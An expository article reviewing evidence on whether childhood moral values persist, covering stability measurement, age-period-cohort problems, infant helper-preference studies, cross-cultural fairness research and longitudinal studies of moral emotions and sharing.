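# Whether moral values learned in childhood persist through life

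## What it means for a moral value to persist

A moral value is a general and lasting view of what matters morally, such as that people should be honest or that one owes loyalty to one's family. Children take on their first moral values from parents, other children, school and the wider society, a process social scientists call socialisation. Psychologists and sociologists have long asked whether people keep these values as they age, and the question matters to moral philosophy too. Many philosophers test ethical theories against the moral judgments that people make on reflection. If those judgments shift from one decade of life to the next, or depend mostly on how people's parents raised them, it becomes less clear what universal ethics could be drawn from them.

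Several answers to the question "Do people change?" can be true of the same people. The answer depends largely on what a researcher measures, and on whether the researcher compares people with their own past or with others of the same age. Some apparent change is only random variation in people's answers, and a difference between old and young people may have nothing to do with growing old.

### Values, judgments, reasons and conduct

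Ruth, an invented woman, ranks honesty near the top of her values both at ten and at sixty. At ten she thinks cheating in an exam is wrong because the teacher would punish it, and she thinks it is wrong for a doctor to keep a fatal diagnosis from a patient. She also tells her parents a fair number of lies. At sixty she still condemns cheating, but now because it is unfair to the other candidates. She no longer condemns the doctor if the patient asked not to know, and she rarely lies.

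Ruth's moral value has persisted. One of her two moral judgments (verdicts that a particular act or practice is right or wrong) has survived, and the other has reversed. Her moral reasoning, the grounds she gives for a judgment, has changed even where the verdict has not. Her moral behaviour has also changed, moving closer to a value she held all along. Whether a researcher would report lifelong stability or a transformation therefore depends on whether they asked Ruth only what matters to her or only for her reasons.

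In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) includes generality in his definition of a value. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a specific action, object or situation. Schwartz also notes that nearly any action bears on several values. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with pleasure and independence. Someone who stops going may have lost one of the first four values, or may still hold them all but now care more about pleasure or independence. Inferring a change of value from a change in a single judgment or habit is therefore risky.

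The four things are connected. *Morality in middle childhood*, a study of children's moral development, summarises a model by the educational researcher Fritz Oser in which internalised values activate judgments, which lead through deliberation and a sense of duty to action. Any of these later steps can change while the value stays the same. There is evidence that the sequence holds to some degree in practice. Makarova, Döring and colleagues (2025) report in *Research on value development in the school context*, a review of work on schoolchildren, that children's values predict their later behaviour, and that behaviour also predicts later values, though more weakly.

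### Keeping one's place and keeping one's score

Suppose five people rate the importance of honesty from 0 to 10 at age twenty and again at fifty. The table shows two possible sets of ratings.

| Person | Age 20 | Age 50, if all rise together | Age 50, if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Beth | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Carlos | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Dana | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Emil | 7 | 9 | 3 |
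| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If all five people's scores rise by two points, every one of them has changed, but Emil still cares most about honesty and Amir least. Psychologists would say that rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their position relative to one another, is perfect. They usually measure it by the correlation between the two occasions, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the order reversed). The group has also undergone mean-level change, a rise or fall in its average. If the order reverses instead, the average stays at 5, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the change, even though the correlation is −1 and four of the five have moved.

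Neither a high correlation nor an unchanged average is enough by itself to show that people kept their values. In real groups, people's relative positions and the group average usually both change to some extent. Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, analysed Harvard students' answers to dilemmas between loyalty to a friend and the rules of society. Over four years the students kept their relative positions moderately well, with correlations a little above .50, while the group as a whole came to favour the friend more.

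If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .50 between earlier and later scores means that two thirds of the people who start in the upper half of the group will still be there later, compared with the half expected by chance.

Researchers sometimes measure another kind of stability, which is whether one person's values stay in the same order of importance. For example, they might check whether someone who once ranked honesty above obedience, and obedience above pleasure, still does. This kind of stability comes closest to what most people mean when they say that a friend has kept her values, and measuring it doesn't require comparing the person with anyone else.

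### Measurement error

People misread questions, answer when tired, or hesitate between two answers and pick one. Psychologists therefore treat an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. With a reliability of .70, 30 per cent of the variation comes from random error.

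Noise makes people seem to trade places when they have not. The errors of one occasion are unrelated to those of the next, so they add nothing to the extent to which the two sets of scores vary together. But they do widen the spread of scores on each occasion, and a correlation is a measure of joint variation divided by those spreads. The observed correlation thus comes out too small. The standard correction undoes the widening:

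$$\text{true correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Suppose a study finds a correlation of .50 over ten years, with a reliability of .70 on both occasions. Correcting for measurement error means dividing .50 by the square root of .70 × .70, which is .70, and this gives about .71. On the bell-curve assumption, the correction raises the estimated share of the upper half who stay there from two thirds to three quarters, although people's values are no steadier than before.

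Correcting for measurement error can change which values look most durable. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The observed correlation over time was .45 for benevolence, the concern for people close to oneself, and .43 for hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure. The benevolence scale had a reliability of .78 and the hedonism scale .62. If each scale was equally reliable at both dates, the corrected correlations are roughly .58 and .70, which makes hedonism look considerably more stable than benevolence. The hedonism score rests on only two questions, so its reliability is itself uncertain and the exact gap deserves little weight.

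The formula assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent, but somebody who misunderstands a question in 2008 may misunderstand it in the same way in 2020. Part of the error then persists too, and the corrected figure is too high. The figure can also remain too low after correction, because researchers mostly estimate reliability from how well the questions in a scale agree with one another on a single day. Such an estimate misses whatever depends on the day itself, such as a passing mood.

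Random error affects group averages less than individual scores, because the errors largely cancel out in a large group. People selected for their extreme answers will tend to look more moderate the next time, even if nothing about them has changed, because some of them gave those answers by chance.

### Age, period and cohort

A survey in 2020 might find that 70-year-olds value obedience more than 20-year-olds do. People may come to value obedience more as they age. But the older group was born in 1950 and the younger in 2000, so the difference may instead arise because parents and schools put more emphasis on obedience in the 1950s. The survey fits both explanations equally well. If age explains the difference, the younger group will come to value obedience more as they get older, but if upbringing explains it, they won't, and obedience will lose support as the older generation dies. Sociologists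 call this second process cohort replacement.

Demographers distinguish between age, period, and birth cohort effects. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, a methodological study, defines age effects as changes that come with growing older, such as the weakening of the heart. It defines period effects as changes that come with calendar time, as when a war or famine raises death rates, and birth cohort effects as differences between generations that neither age nor calendar time explains, often because a generation shared some formative experience. A terrorist attack, for example, might have a period effect on moral values by leading people of all ages to care more about security.

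More data help less than one might hope, because the three quantities are tied together. As *Blame it on my youth*, a study of attitudes towards immigration, puts the relation, age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so anyone who knows two of them knows the third. Every simple comparison therefore mixes two influences:

- Old and young people on one date differ in age and in cohort.
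- The same people on two dates differ in age and in period.
- People of thirty in 1990 and people of thirty in 2020 differ in period and in cohort.

Suppose concern for obedience rises by one point with each year of age and nothing else affects it. The scores would be the same if age had no effect, each calendar year added a point for everyone, and each later year of birth subtracted a point. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* proves the general case: one can add any amount to the yearly slopes for age and cohort, subtract the same amount from the slope for period, and the model fits equally well. From the data alone, researchers can identify only departures from a straight line, such as a sudden jump at all ages in a single year. To separate the steady trends, they need an assumption from outside the data.

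A panel study questions the same people on several occasions, so it can separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. In the Dutch panel, younger generations valued hedonism more than older ones on any one date, so a single survey could have suggested that people value pleasure less as they age. But hedonism did not fall over twelve years in any of the four generations that Leijen and colleagues compared, and they concluded that the difference lay between generations. A panel cannot rule out period effects, though. A financial crisis and a refugee crisis occurred during those twelve years, and either could have changed other values in people of every age.

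Many findings about age and morality still rely on data collected at a single point in time. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) surveyed about 2,500 adults in Britain and the United States and estimated that an 80-year-old scores 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old on a group of values that includes loyalty, authority and purity. They point out that this large gap could come from maturing, from the times in which the older people grew up, or from both.

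### Two questionnaires

Most of the long-running studies of values use one of two families of questionnaires.

Schwartz derives ten broad goals from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. He arranges the goals in a circle, with goals that are easy to pursue together side by side and conflicting goals opposite each other.

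| Part of the circle | Values | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | concern for the welfare of others |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security | order, restraint and keeping the past |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | one's own success and standing |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | independence, novelty and challenge |

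Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and conservation opposite openness to change. Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between openness and self-enhancement. Not all ten are moral values. Benevolence and universalism, which covers justice and the protection of all people, come closest, but many people also see tradition and conformity as duties.

In the most widely used versions of the Schwartz value scales, respondents read short descriptions of a person and mark how similar that person is to them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives this example for conformity: "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." The descriptions deliberately avoid naming particular situations. Older surveys had asked people to choose among national goals, and when researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs"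 in one list, the number of people they classed as materialists changed substantially. Answers to such questions reflect the state of the economy as well as the respondent's values, and the two influences are hard to separate over time.

Moral foundations theory is more directly about morality. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that cultures build their different moralities on a few concerns available to people everywhere: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into equality, the view that people should receive the same, and proportionality, the view that they should receive what they have earned. Respondents to its revised questionnaire rate 36 statements, six for each concern, by how well each describes them or their opinions. One authority statement is "I think obedience to parents is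 an important virtue."

The original version also had a part on "judgments", but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*, a critical essay on the theory, objects that the statements in that part are general too. Someone could keep agreeing that chastity is a virtue while changing her mind about every actual case. So neither family of questionnaires is good at detecting changes in people's judgments of particular cases.

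These measures also differ in which changes they can detect. Researchers who use Schwartz's values usually study priorities, by comparing each value with the person's average across all of them. One value can then rise only if another falls, and a person who came to care more about everything would seem unchanged. Scores on the moral foundations can all rise together, but only to the top of the scale. In Zakharin and Bates's samples, the average for care was about 4 on a scale that ends at 5, and people who already gave the top mark could not show more concern with age.

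Reliability sets a further limit. Even if nobody's true position changed, the expected correlation between two measurements would be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, used in the European Social Survey, the average reliability of the ten values is .57, so perfect stability would show up as a correlation of about .57. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) cites reliabilities for the original moral foundations questionnaire that range from .24 for loyalty to .69 for fairness, compared with .73 to .95 for the revised one. A weak correlation over time on the original loyalty scale is therefore almost no evidence about whether people keep valuing loyalty.

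### What researchers have expected to find

Those who stress early socialisation expect childhood values to last, so that people keep their positions relative to their peers and generations remain different as they age. Stage theorists, most notably the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, expect moral reasoning to develop through a fixed order of stages, whether or not the conclusions it supports change. Proponents of the active updating model expect adults to keep adapting to new roles and events, with each change of view becoming the starting point for the next, while proponents of the rival settled dispositions model expect people to drift back to a fixed baseline. Behaviour geneticists, who compare closer and more distant relatives, expect inherited differences to emerge more strongly with age, as grown children leave home and choose their own company and surroundings.

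## What young children in different societies share, and when they diverge

In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), the psychologist Kiley Hamlin defended the hypothesis that humans have an innate moral core, a basic sense of right and wrong that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits what later experience can change. If people everywhere shared such lasting values, those values would be an obvious starting point for a universal ethics. Researchers have tested whether infants have such a core, but none of the studies below followed the children into adulthood, so the claim that it lasts is still a conjecture.

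### Infants who prefer helpers

Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported the best-known experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. On some trials a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up, and on others a third shape, the hinderer, pushed it down. After the infants had seen both events many times, an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral shape and the neutral shape to the hinderer, which suggests that they liked the helper and disliked the hinderer. When the object on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself, infants had no preference between the shapes that pushed it.

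In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quoted, the three psychologists argued that the infants' choices share one crucial component with moral judgments, because the infants were third parties with nothing to gain or lose from what they saw. The psychologists did not claim that babies have a full morality.

Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). In the original displays, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may just like whatever they associate with bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants chose the hinderer. Hamlin answered in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that Scarf's climber had not kept its eyes on the top of the hill, so infants could not tell what it wanted. She tested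 gaze against bouncing and found that infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber's gaze towards its goal.

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper, compared with 62.5 and 50 per cent in the repetitions. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill version with detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

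The largest test, which Hamlin helped to lead, came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant studies. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old in 37 laboratories, and kept 567 for the analysis. Every laboratory used the same videos of the hill. About 49 per cent of the infants who saw the social version chose the helper, and about 56 per cent of those who saw an inanimate object on the hill chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. With roughly 300 infants in the social version, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. This rules out a preference as strong as the one found in 2007 for these videos, but not a very slight one. The team concluded that the effect is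 weaker than earlier work had suggested, or absent, or that it develops later.

Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part, warned in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) against concluding that the original finding was false. Although the project tested many infants, it used only one set of videos, which may have been too fast or otherwise unsuitable. He admitted that this defence is uncomfortable, because many experts had worked together on a display meant to bring out the preference and had not succeeded.

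Hamlin replied with new data. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 infants a recorded puppet show over a video call. A bear drops its ball, and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. The infants then looked at the helpful rabbit for 10.1 seconds on average and at the other for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a preference for the helper and ManyBabies did not. Earlier studies had found larger effects with the ball show than with the hill show, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. ManyBabies also tested infants soon after the pandemic lockdowns, when babies may have been wary of unfamiliar experimenters.

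The lockdowns can't explain the failures of Salvadori's and Schlingloff's teams, which came earlier. The new experiment changed the story, the measure and the setting at once, so it can't show which change mattered. Hamlin has also recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the lab but not online, according to the notes to It's Innate's podcast interview *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026).

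Pooling all the studies gives stronger evidence that infants prefer helpful characters than ManyBabies alone. Analyses from 2018 and 2024 found that between 58 and 68 per cent of infants prefer the more helpful or kinder character, and Woo and colleagues regard the overall preference as robust even when the studies that failed to find it are included. Francesco Margoni and Alvin Tan have since extended the pooled analysis to 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers in *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (2026). Pooled averages can overstate the preference because small studies that find nothing are the most likely to go unpublished, though Margoni and Tan did include unpublished studies.

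Some evidence comes from even younger babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-olds pairs of looping videos side by side, one of a helpful or friendly event and one of an unhelpful or unfriendly event. The newborns looked longer at the friendly events, but only when the figures interacted socially. The study included 90 newborns, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*. Babies this young have had little time for moral teaching, so if other laboratories replicate the result, it would be the best evidence so far that some preference precedes upbringing.

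Even so, a preference for looking at helpers is much less than a moral value. An infant may be drawn to a helper because helpers make useful companions, without thinking that hindering is wrong. The preference also disappears easily. In another experiment, Woo and colleagues showed infants a rabbit that acted one way once and then the opposite way four times in a row. When infants saw this rabbit and a fully consistent one, 35 of 69 looked longer at the more helpful of the two, about what chance would produce. If infants cannot tell a mostly kind individual from a consistently unkind one, they do not yet have much of a moral value that could persist into later life.

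### Harm and convention

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them what they think is wrong and why. Kohlberg, the stage theorist, believed that young children make little distinction between what is wrong and what adults forbid or punish. From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues argued that this underestimates them. According to Turiel's social domain theory, children develop separate bodies of knowledge about different parts of social life. These include a moral domain, which concerns harm, fairness and rights, and a conventional domain, which concerns rules that keep a group in order but could have been different, such as what to wear to school or how to address a teacher.

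To find out how a child classifies an act, an interviewer describes a simple case, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and then varies the circumstances:

- Would it be all right if the teacher said it was allowed?
- Would it be all right if there were no rule against it?
- Would it be all right in another school, or in another country?

A child who says that hitting would still be wrong in all these circumstances is treating it as a moral matter, while one who says that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher agreed is treating the rule as a convention. The interviewer also asks for reasons, and children tend to mention pain or unfairness for moral matters and rules or customs for conventions.

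Judith Smetana and Judith Braeges (1990) traced the distinction between moral and conventional offences in two- and three-year-olds. Children just over two did not draw it. Children nearing three were more likely to say that the moral offences would also be wrong elsewhere, and by three and a half they also judged these offences to be wrong regardless of rules or authority. Donna Weston and Turiel (1980) told children between five and eleven about schools with unusual policies. Most accepted that a school might let children go without clothes on a hot day, but not that it might let them hit each other.

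These interviews come closer to measuring moral belief than any puppet study, because the children commit themselves to a verdict and defend it. Researchers have found similar answers in several countries, including South Korea and Nigeria. But the children judge simple playground cases, and in harder cases even adults sometimes accept harm that authority permits. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Far more accepted the whipping in a version set three hundred years ago, when law and custom allowed it, than in one set today.

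The anthropologist Richard Shweder raised a more serious challenge. With Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller (1987), he interviewed children and adults in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and in Hyde Park, a neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian interviewees regarded few rules as mere conventions. Many said it would be wrong in any society for a widow to eat fish, or for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Most of the Americans considered these matters of local custom or personal choice. By age five, the children's judgments already resembled those of the adults around them. The two groups did agree on some things, such as that breaking a promise is wrong. Shweder concluded that the line between morality and convention is a product of culture.

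Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that much of the disagreement was about facts. Many people in Bhubaneswar believed that a widow who ate fish would offend her husband's spirit and bring suffering on herself. Given that belief, they were condemning harm, just as Chicagoans do when they condemn hitting. The same moral value can lead to opposite judgments in people with different beliefs about the world. If this reply is right, children in the two cities might share much more than their answers suggest.

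Jonathan Haidt, who later co-founded moral foundations theory, tried to settle the question with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) by telling stories in which nobody gets hurt to adults and children aged ten to twelve in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a woman cuts up an old flag to clean her toilet. Well-off students in Philadelphia mostly found the acts distasteful but not immoral. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, often said that someone should stop such people and that the acts would be wrong in any country. The difference remained when Haidt and his colleagues accounted for whether participants thought anyone had been harmed.

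Shweder's and Haidt's findings are strong evidence against the idea that everyone's morality is only about harm and fairness. They are weaker evidence against the claim that children everywhere recognise unprovoked harm as wrong, since neither researcher found a society where hitting other children is a matter of taste. Children in different societies seem to share a narrow set of moral judgments, and they add others early. Children in Bhubaneswar had done so by age five, which is about the youngest age at which researchers can ask children to rank general values.

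### Sharing and fairness

Children begin helping others in infancy. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on young children, 12-month-olds point to show an adult where a missing object is, and by 14 months infants hand people things that are out of reach. Sharing is harder when it means giving up something of their own, and 18-month-olds do little of it even when someone clearly asks.

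Young children's generosity also varies across societies. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review critical of the idea that young children are naturally generous, describes a study of three- and five-year-olds from seven cultural groups. Each child divided six or seven pieces of food with the experimenter. In four of the seven groups, the most common response was to keep everything. Selfishness fell with age in several groups but not all, and when the food was more valuable, children of both ages were overwhelmingly selfish in all but one group.

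Bailey House and colleagues (2013) studied a much wider range of ages, testing 326 children between three and fourteen and 120 adults in six societies: the Aka of central Africa, the Himba of Namibia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, villagers in Fiji, and residents of Los Angeles. In one game, the player could take one reward and give one to a partner, or take two and leave the partner with none. In the other, the player received one reward either way and chose only whether the partner got one too.

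When children could be generous without giving anything up, they did so more often with age, and the societies differed little. When sharing meant giving something up, it first became less common in all six societies as children approached middle childhood (about ages six to eleven). The societies then diverged, as older children's choices came to resemble those of the adults around them.

House and colleagues compared children of different ages at one point in time, so any differences between age groups could be due to age or generation. This design also cannot show whether the most generous five-year-olds become the most generous teenagers.

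Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) studied fairness in 866 pairs of children aged four to fifteen from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter laid out sweets for both children, and one of them decided whether to accept the division or reject it. If the child rejected it, neither got anything. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries were rejecting offers that gave them one sweet and their partner four, although they started doing so at different ages. Children in only three countries, Canada, Uganda and the United States, also came to reject offers that gave them four sweets and their partner one, and they did so later.

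The reaction found in all seven countries, refusing to get less than a partner, is the one that least needs a moral explanation. A child who refuses may believe in equality or may just hate getting less. Refusing an unfair advantage is much better evidence of a belief in equality, and the countries differed on this.

Games with a handful of sweets also may not reflect how children share in daily life. In *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, Crittenden and Zes (2015) analysed how children of the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, gave food to one another. Older children shared more often and gave more. The children favoured relatives, but most sharing was reciprocal, both with relatives and with others. A Hadza child who keeps the sweets in an experiment may be generous towards a cousin who gave her berries last week.

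Children's choices also don't reliably show what they believe is right. Craig Smith, Blake and Paul Harris (2013) gave stickers to American children aged three to eight. Even the youngest said that they and other children should share equally, but they kept most of the stickers. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds tended to do what they said was right. So when four-year-olds in two societies both keep the larger share, their behaviour doesn't show whether they agree that this is fine, agree that it is wrong but do it anyway, or have no view at all.

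A later study by House and colleagues (2020) partly explains why societies diverge when they do. In eight societies, including the Hadza, the Shuar and city dwellers in Germany, India, Argentina and the United States, they asked adults which choice in the costly game was the right one. These judgements predicted how much each society's adults shared. Children also watched a video of an adult who presented one of the choices as right, then made their own choice. The video had little influence on young children. During middle childhood, children increasingly followed it, in much the same way in every society, and their ordinary sharing began to differ between societies at the same age.

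On this evidence, one of the clearest things children share is a growing readiness to adopt whatever norm the adults around them endorse. This readiness would lead them to different values in different places, and it could change their values again if they moved to a society with other norms or the norms of their own society changed.

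## Moral feelings and concern for others from nursery school to early adulthood

Very few researchers have measured an aspect of morality in young children and then tested the same people as adults. Two studies that did so began in nursery schools. Researchers in Munich asked children how a wrongdoer feels, and researchers in Arizona counted how often children shared their toys. Neither team asked the children what they valued, so the findings alone don't show whether moral values last.

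### How does the thief feel?

Most four- and five-year-olds know that stealing is wrong, but they expect a thief to be happy because he got what he wanted. Children begin to say that he would feel bad only at about age seven. Psychologists use the term "moral emotion attributions" for the emotions that people expect to follow a wrong act. To test them, an interviewer tells a story about a child who is tempted to break a moral rule, checks that the listener knows the rule, and then says that the child gave in. The interviewer then asks how the wrongdoer feels and why. An answer counts as moral if the listener says that the wrongdoer feels bad because the act was wrong, but not if he is only afraid of being caught.

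*Moral emotion attributions and personality traits as long-term predictors of antisocial conduct* (Krettenauer, Asendorpf and Nunner-Winkler, 2013) used data from a study of 232 Munich children born in 1980 and 1981. The children heard four such stories at five, seven and eleven. At 18 and 23, they imagined themselves in similar situations and said what they would do, how they would feel, and why. In one situation, they have promised to hold a bicycle for a buyer at a reduced price when someone else offers the full price. At 23, 143 of them also reported how often in the past year they had dodged fares, driven after drinking, bullied, lied, broken promises or stolen, and how many criminal charges they had faced since turning 18.

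Children's answers at five, seven and eleven were unrelated to their antisocial behaviour at 23. The standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, were .00 for the two earlier ages combined and −.01 for age eleven. People who gave more moral answers at 18 behaved considerably better afterwards, with a coefficient of −.43. Preschool teachers' ratings of aggression also predicted antisocial behaviour at 23, with a coefficient of .24. If scores followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the more aggressive half of the preschoolers would be in the more antisocial half at 23, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

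Conscientious and agreeable people tend to behave better, and they may also give more moral answers. The researchers therefore added ratings of both traits at every age, along with intelligence, to a calculation that already included moral answers from all ages. The coefficient for age 18 weakened only from −.29 to −.25, and the one for age 23 strengthened from −.27 to −.29. The moral answers thus provided information about conduct that the personality ratings did not.

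Some of the sudden predictive power at 18 may come from the change in the test. The children described someone else's feelings, while the adults described their own intentions. Someone who would break his promise to the bicycle buyer may well report having broken promises, so the adult test comes close to measuring the outcome itself. The answers at 23 also can't predict conduct that had already happened.

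Children heard the same kind of story at five, seven and eleven, so a change of test can't explain why their earlier scores had so little to do with their scores at eleven. Those who, at five or seven, expected the thief to feel awful were only slightly more likely than others to expect this at eleven. But in a pooled analysis of 42 studies, Malti and Krettenauer found that moral emotion attributions went along with better behaviour, and that the link was about as strong in young children as in adolescents. Young children's answers therefore seem to reflect real differences between them that don't last.

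The differences become more durable in adolescence. Bäker (2023), in *Stability and cross-lagged relations among callous-unemotional traits, moral identity, moral emotion attribution*, found a correlation of .52 over one year in 130 German pupils, mostly in their early teens. In Munich the correlation between 18 and 23 was .36. If scores follow a bell curve, 62 per cent of the people in the upper half at 18 would still be in it at 23.

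The Munich study had lost 89 of its original 232 children by the last interview. When they were small, the children who dropped out had been more aggressive, less conscientious and less likely to give moral answers than those who stayed, each by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Losing people from one end of the range usually weakens correlations, so the study may have missed a modest link between early moral feelings and adult conduct. Even if dropout had been random, a true correlation of .10 would usually go undetected in a group of 143.

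### The bicycle and the purse

The Munich researchers mainly compared people with one another, but a larger Swiss study shows how a whole group's answers changed. *The Development of Moral Emotions and Decision-Making From Adolescence to Early Adulthood* (Krettenauer, Colasante and colleagues, 2014) describes this study, which began with 1,258 fifteen-year-olds and included further interviews at 18 and 21. The participants heard a version of the bicycle story in which they have agreed to sell a bicycle for 420 francs and a second buyer offers 500. They also imagined finding a purse that contained 150 francs and its owner's identity card.

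At every age, the most common answer was to do the right thing and feel good about it, and this answer became more common over the six years. Most of the change came in the bicycle story. At 15, participants were more willing to break their promise to the buyer than to keep the purse, but by 21 this difference had disappeared. Promise-breakers who expected to feel bad and those who expected to feel fine both became rarer, so the change was largely in what participants said they would do, and not just in how they expected to feel about it.

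Over a third of the sample had dropped out by age 21. At 15, those who later dropped out had been more likely than those who stayed to say that they would keep the purse and feel good about it (9.4 per cent compared with 5.3 per cent). But they had answered the bicycle story much like everyone else, so dropout probably doesn't explain the improvement on that story. Another possible explanation is that 80 francs is less tempting at 21 than at 15, since someone who earns a wage can find a promise easier to keep without valuing promises any more than before.

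The study also has mixed results on whether early differences last. Participants who described themselves as unsympathetic at 15 had caught up with the others by 21 in how often they chose the moral option and felt good about it. But those whose parents described them as unsympathetic became slightly more likely to choose the selfish option and feel good about it.

### Sharing toys at four

The American psychologist Nancy Eisenberg began by observing children's behavior. In the 1970s, observers in a preschool watched each child for at least 70 two-minute periods over several weeks. They noted each time a child gave something away, lent something or helped, and whether another child had asked. Eisenberg expected unprompted sharing to be the best sign of concern for others, because the child gives something up. Children who often share when asked may be unassertive, so other children keep asking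 them.

Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues (1999), in *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions*, followed 32 of the original 37 children into their early twenties. Researchers had tested the children's generosity at intervals. At ages nine to twelve, for example, they gave each child eight nickels for taking part, then left the child alone with a collection tin for poor children. Teenagers could take extra questionnaires home and post them back as a favour. The table shows when spontaneous sharing at four or five predicted the later measures.

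| Later measure | Ages tested | Ages at which early sharing predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to poor children | 9–12 | 9–12 |
| Extra questionnaires returned | 13–18 | 17–18 |
| Mother's report of helpfulness | 13–18 | 15–18 |
| Own report of helpful conduct and attitudes | 13–24 | 15–16 and 19–24 |
| Own report of sympathy | 13–24 | 13–22 |
| Friends' reports of sympathy | 19–24 | 19–24 |
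| Friends' reports of considerate conduct | 19–24 | mostly none |

Eisenberg (2017) reported in her lecture slides, *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children’s Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding*, that early sharing remained linked to how helpful people said they were until they were 27 to 32. Friends also described the early sharers as more sympathetic in their twenties and thirties.

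A link across more than twenty years is remarkable, but it is based on very few acts of sharing. Children spontaneously shared an average of .023 times per two-minute period, or about twice per child in two to four hours of observation. One more act of sharing could have moved a child well up the ranking. Such a crude measure would normally obscure a real connection, so the true link could be stronger than the one measured.

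The small sample makes it just as easy to overestimate the correlations. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about .30 to pass the team's lenient threshold for the results in the table, and about .35 to pass the usual one. Weaker correlations don't count as findings, so the ones that do are likely to be too high on average. An observed correlation of .40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from .06 to .66. The children also came from only three preschool classes, and their parents were unusually well educated.

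Another worry is the number of tests, since comparing one behaviour with dozens of later measures will produce some matches by chance. But the team ran the same comparisons for spontaneous helping and for sharing on request, and found no more matches than chance would produce. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the results on spontaneous sharing, though still a possible one, because the later measures overlap. Someone who calls herself sympathetic at 17 will probably do so again at 19, and a single chance match would then appear twice. The difference between the two kinds of sharing also became less clear in later follow-ups, as children who had shared on request came to describe themselves as helpful and sympathetic adults too.

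If the link between early sharing and later helpfulness is real, lasting sympathy may explain it. Once the researchers accounted for how sympathetic participants said they were at 15 to 18, early sharing no longer helped to predict how helpful they said they were at 19 to 24. Teenage helpfulness did not explain later sympathy in the same way. Since participants rated their own sympathy and helpfulness, part of this pattern may reflect a consistent self-image.

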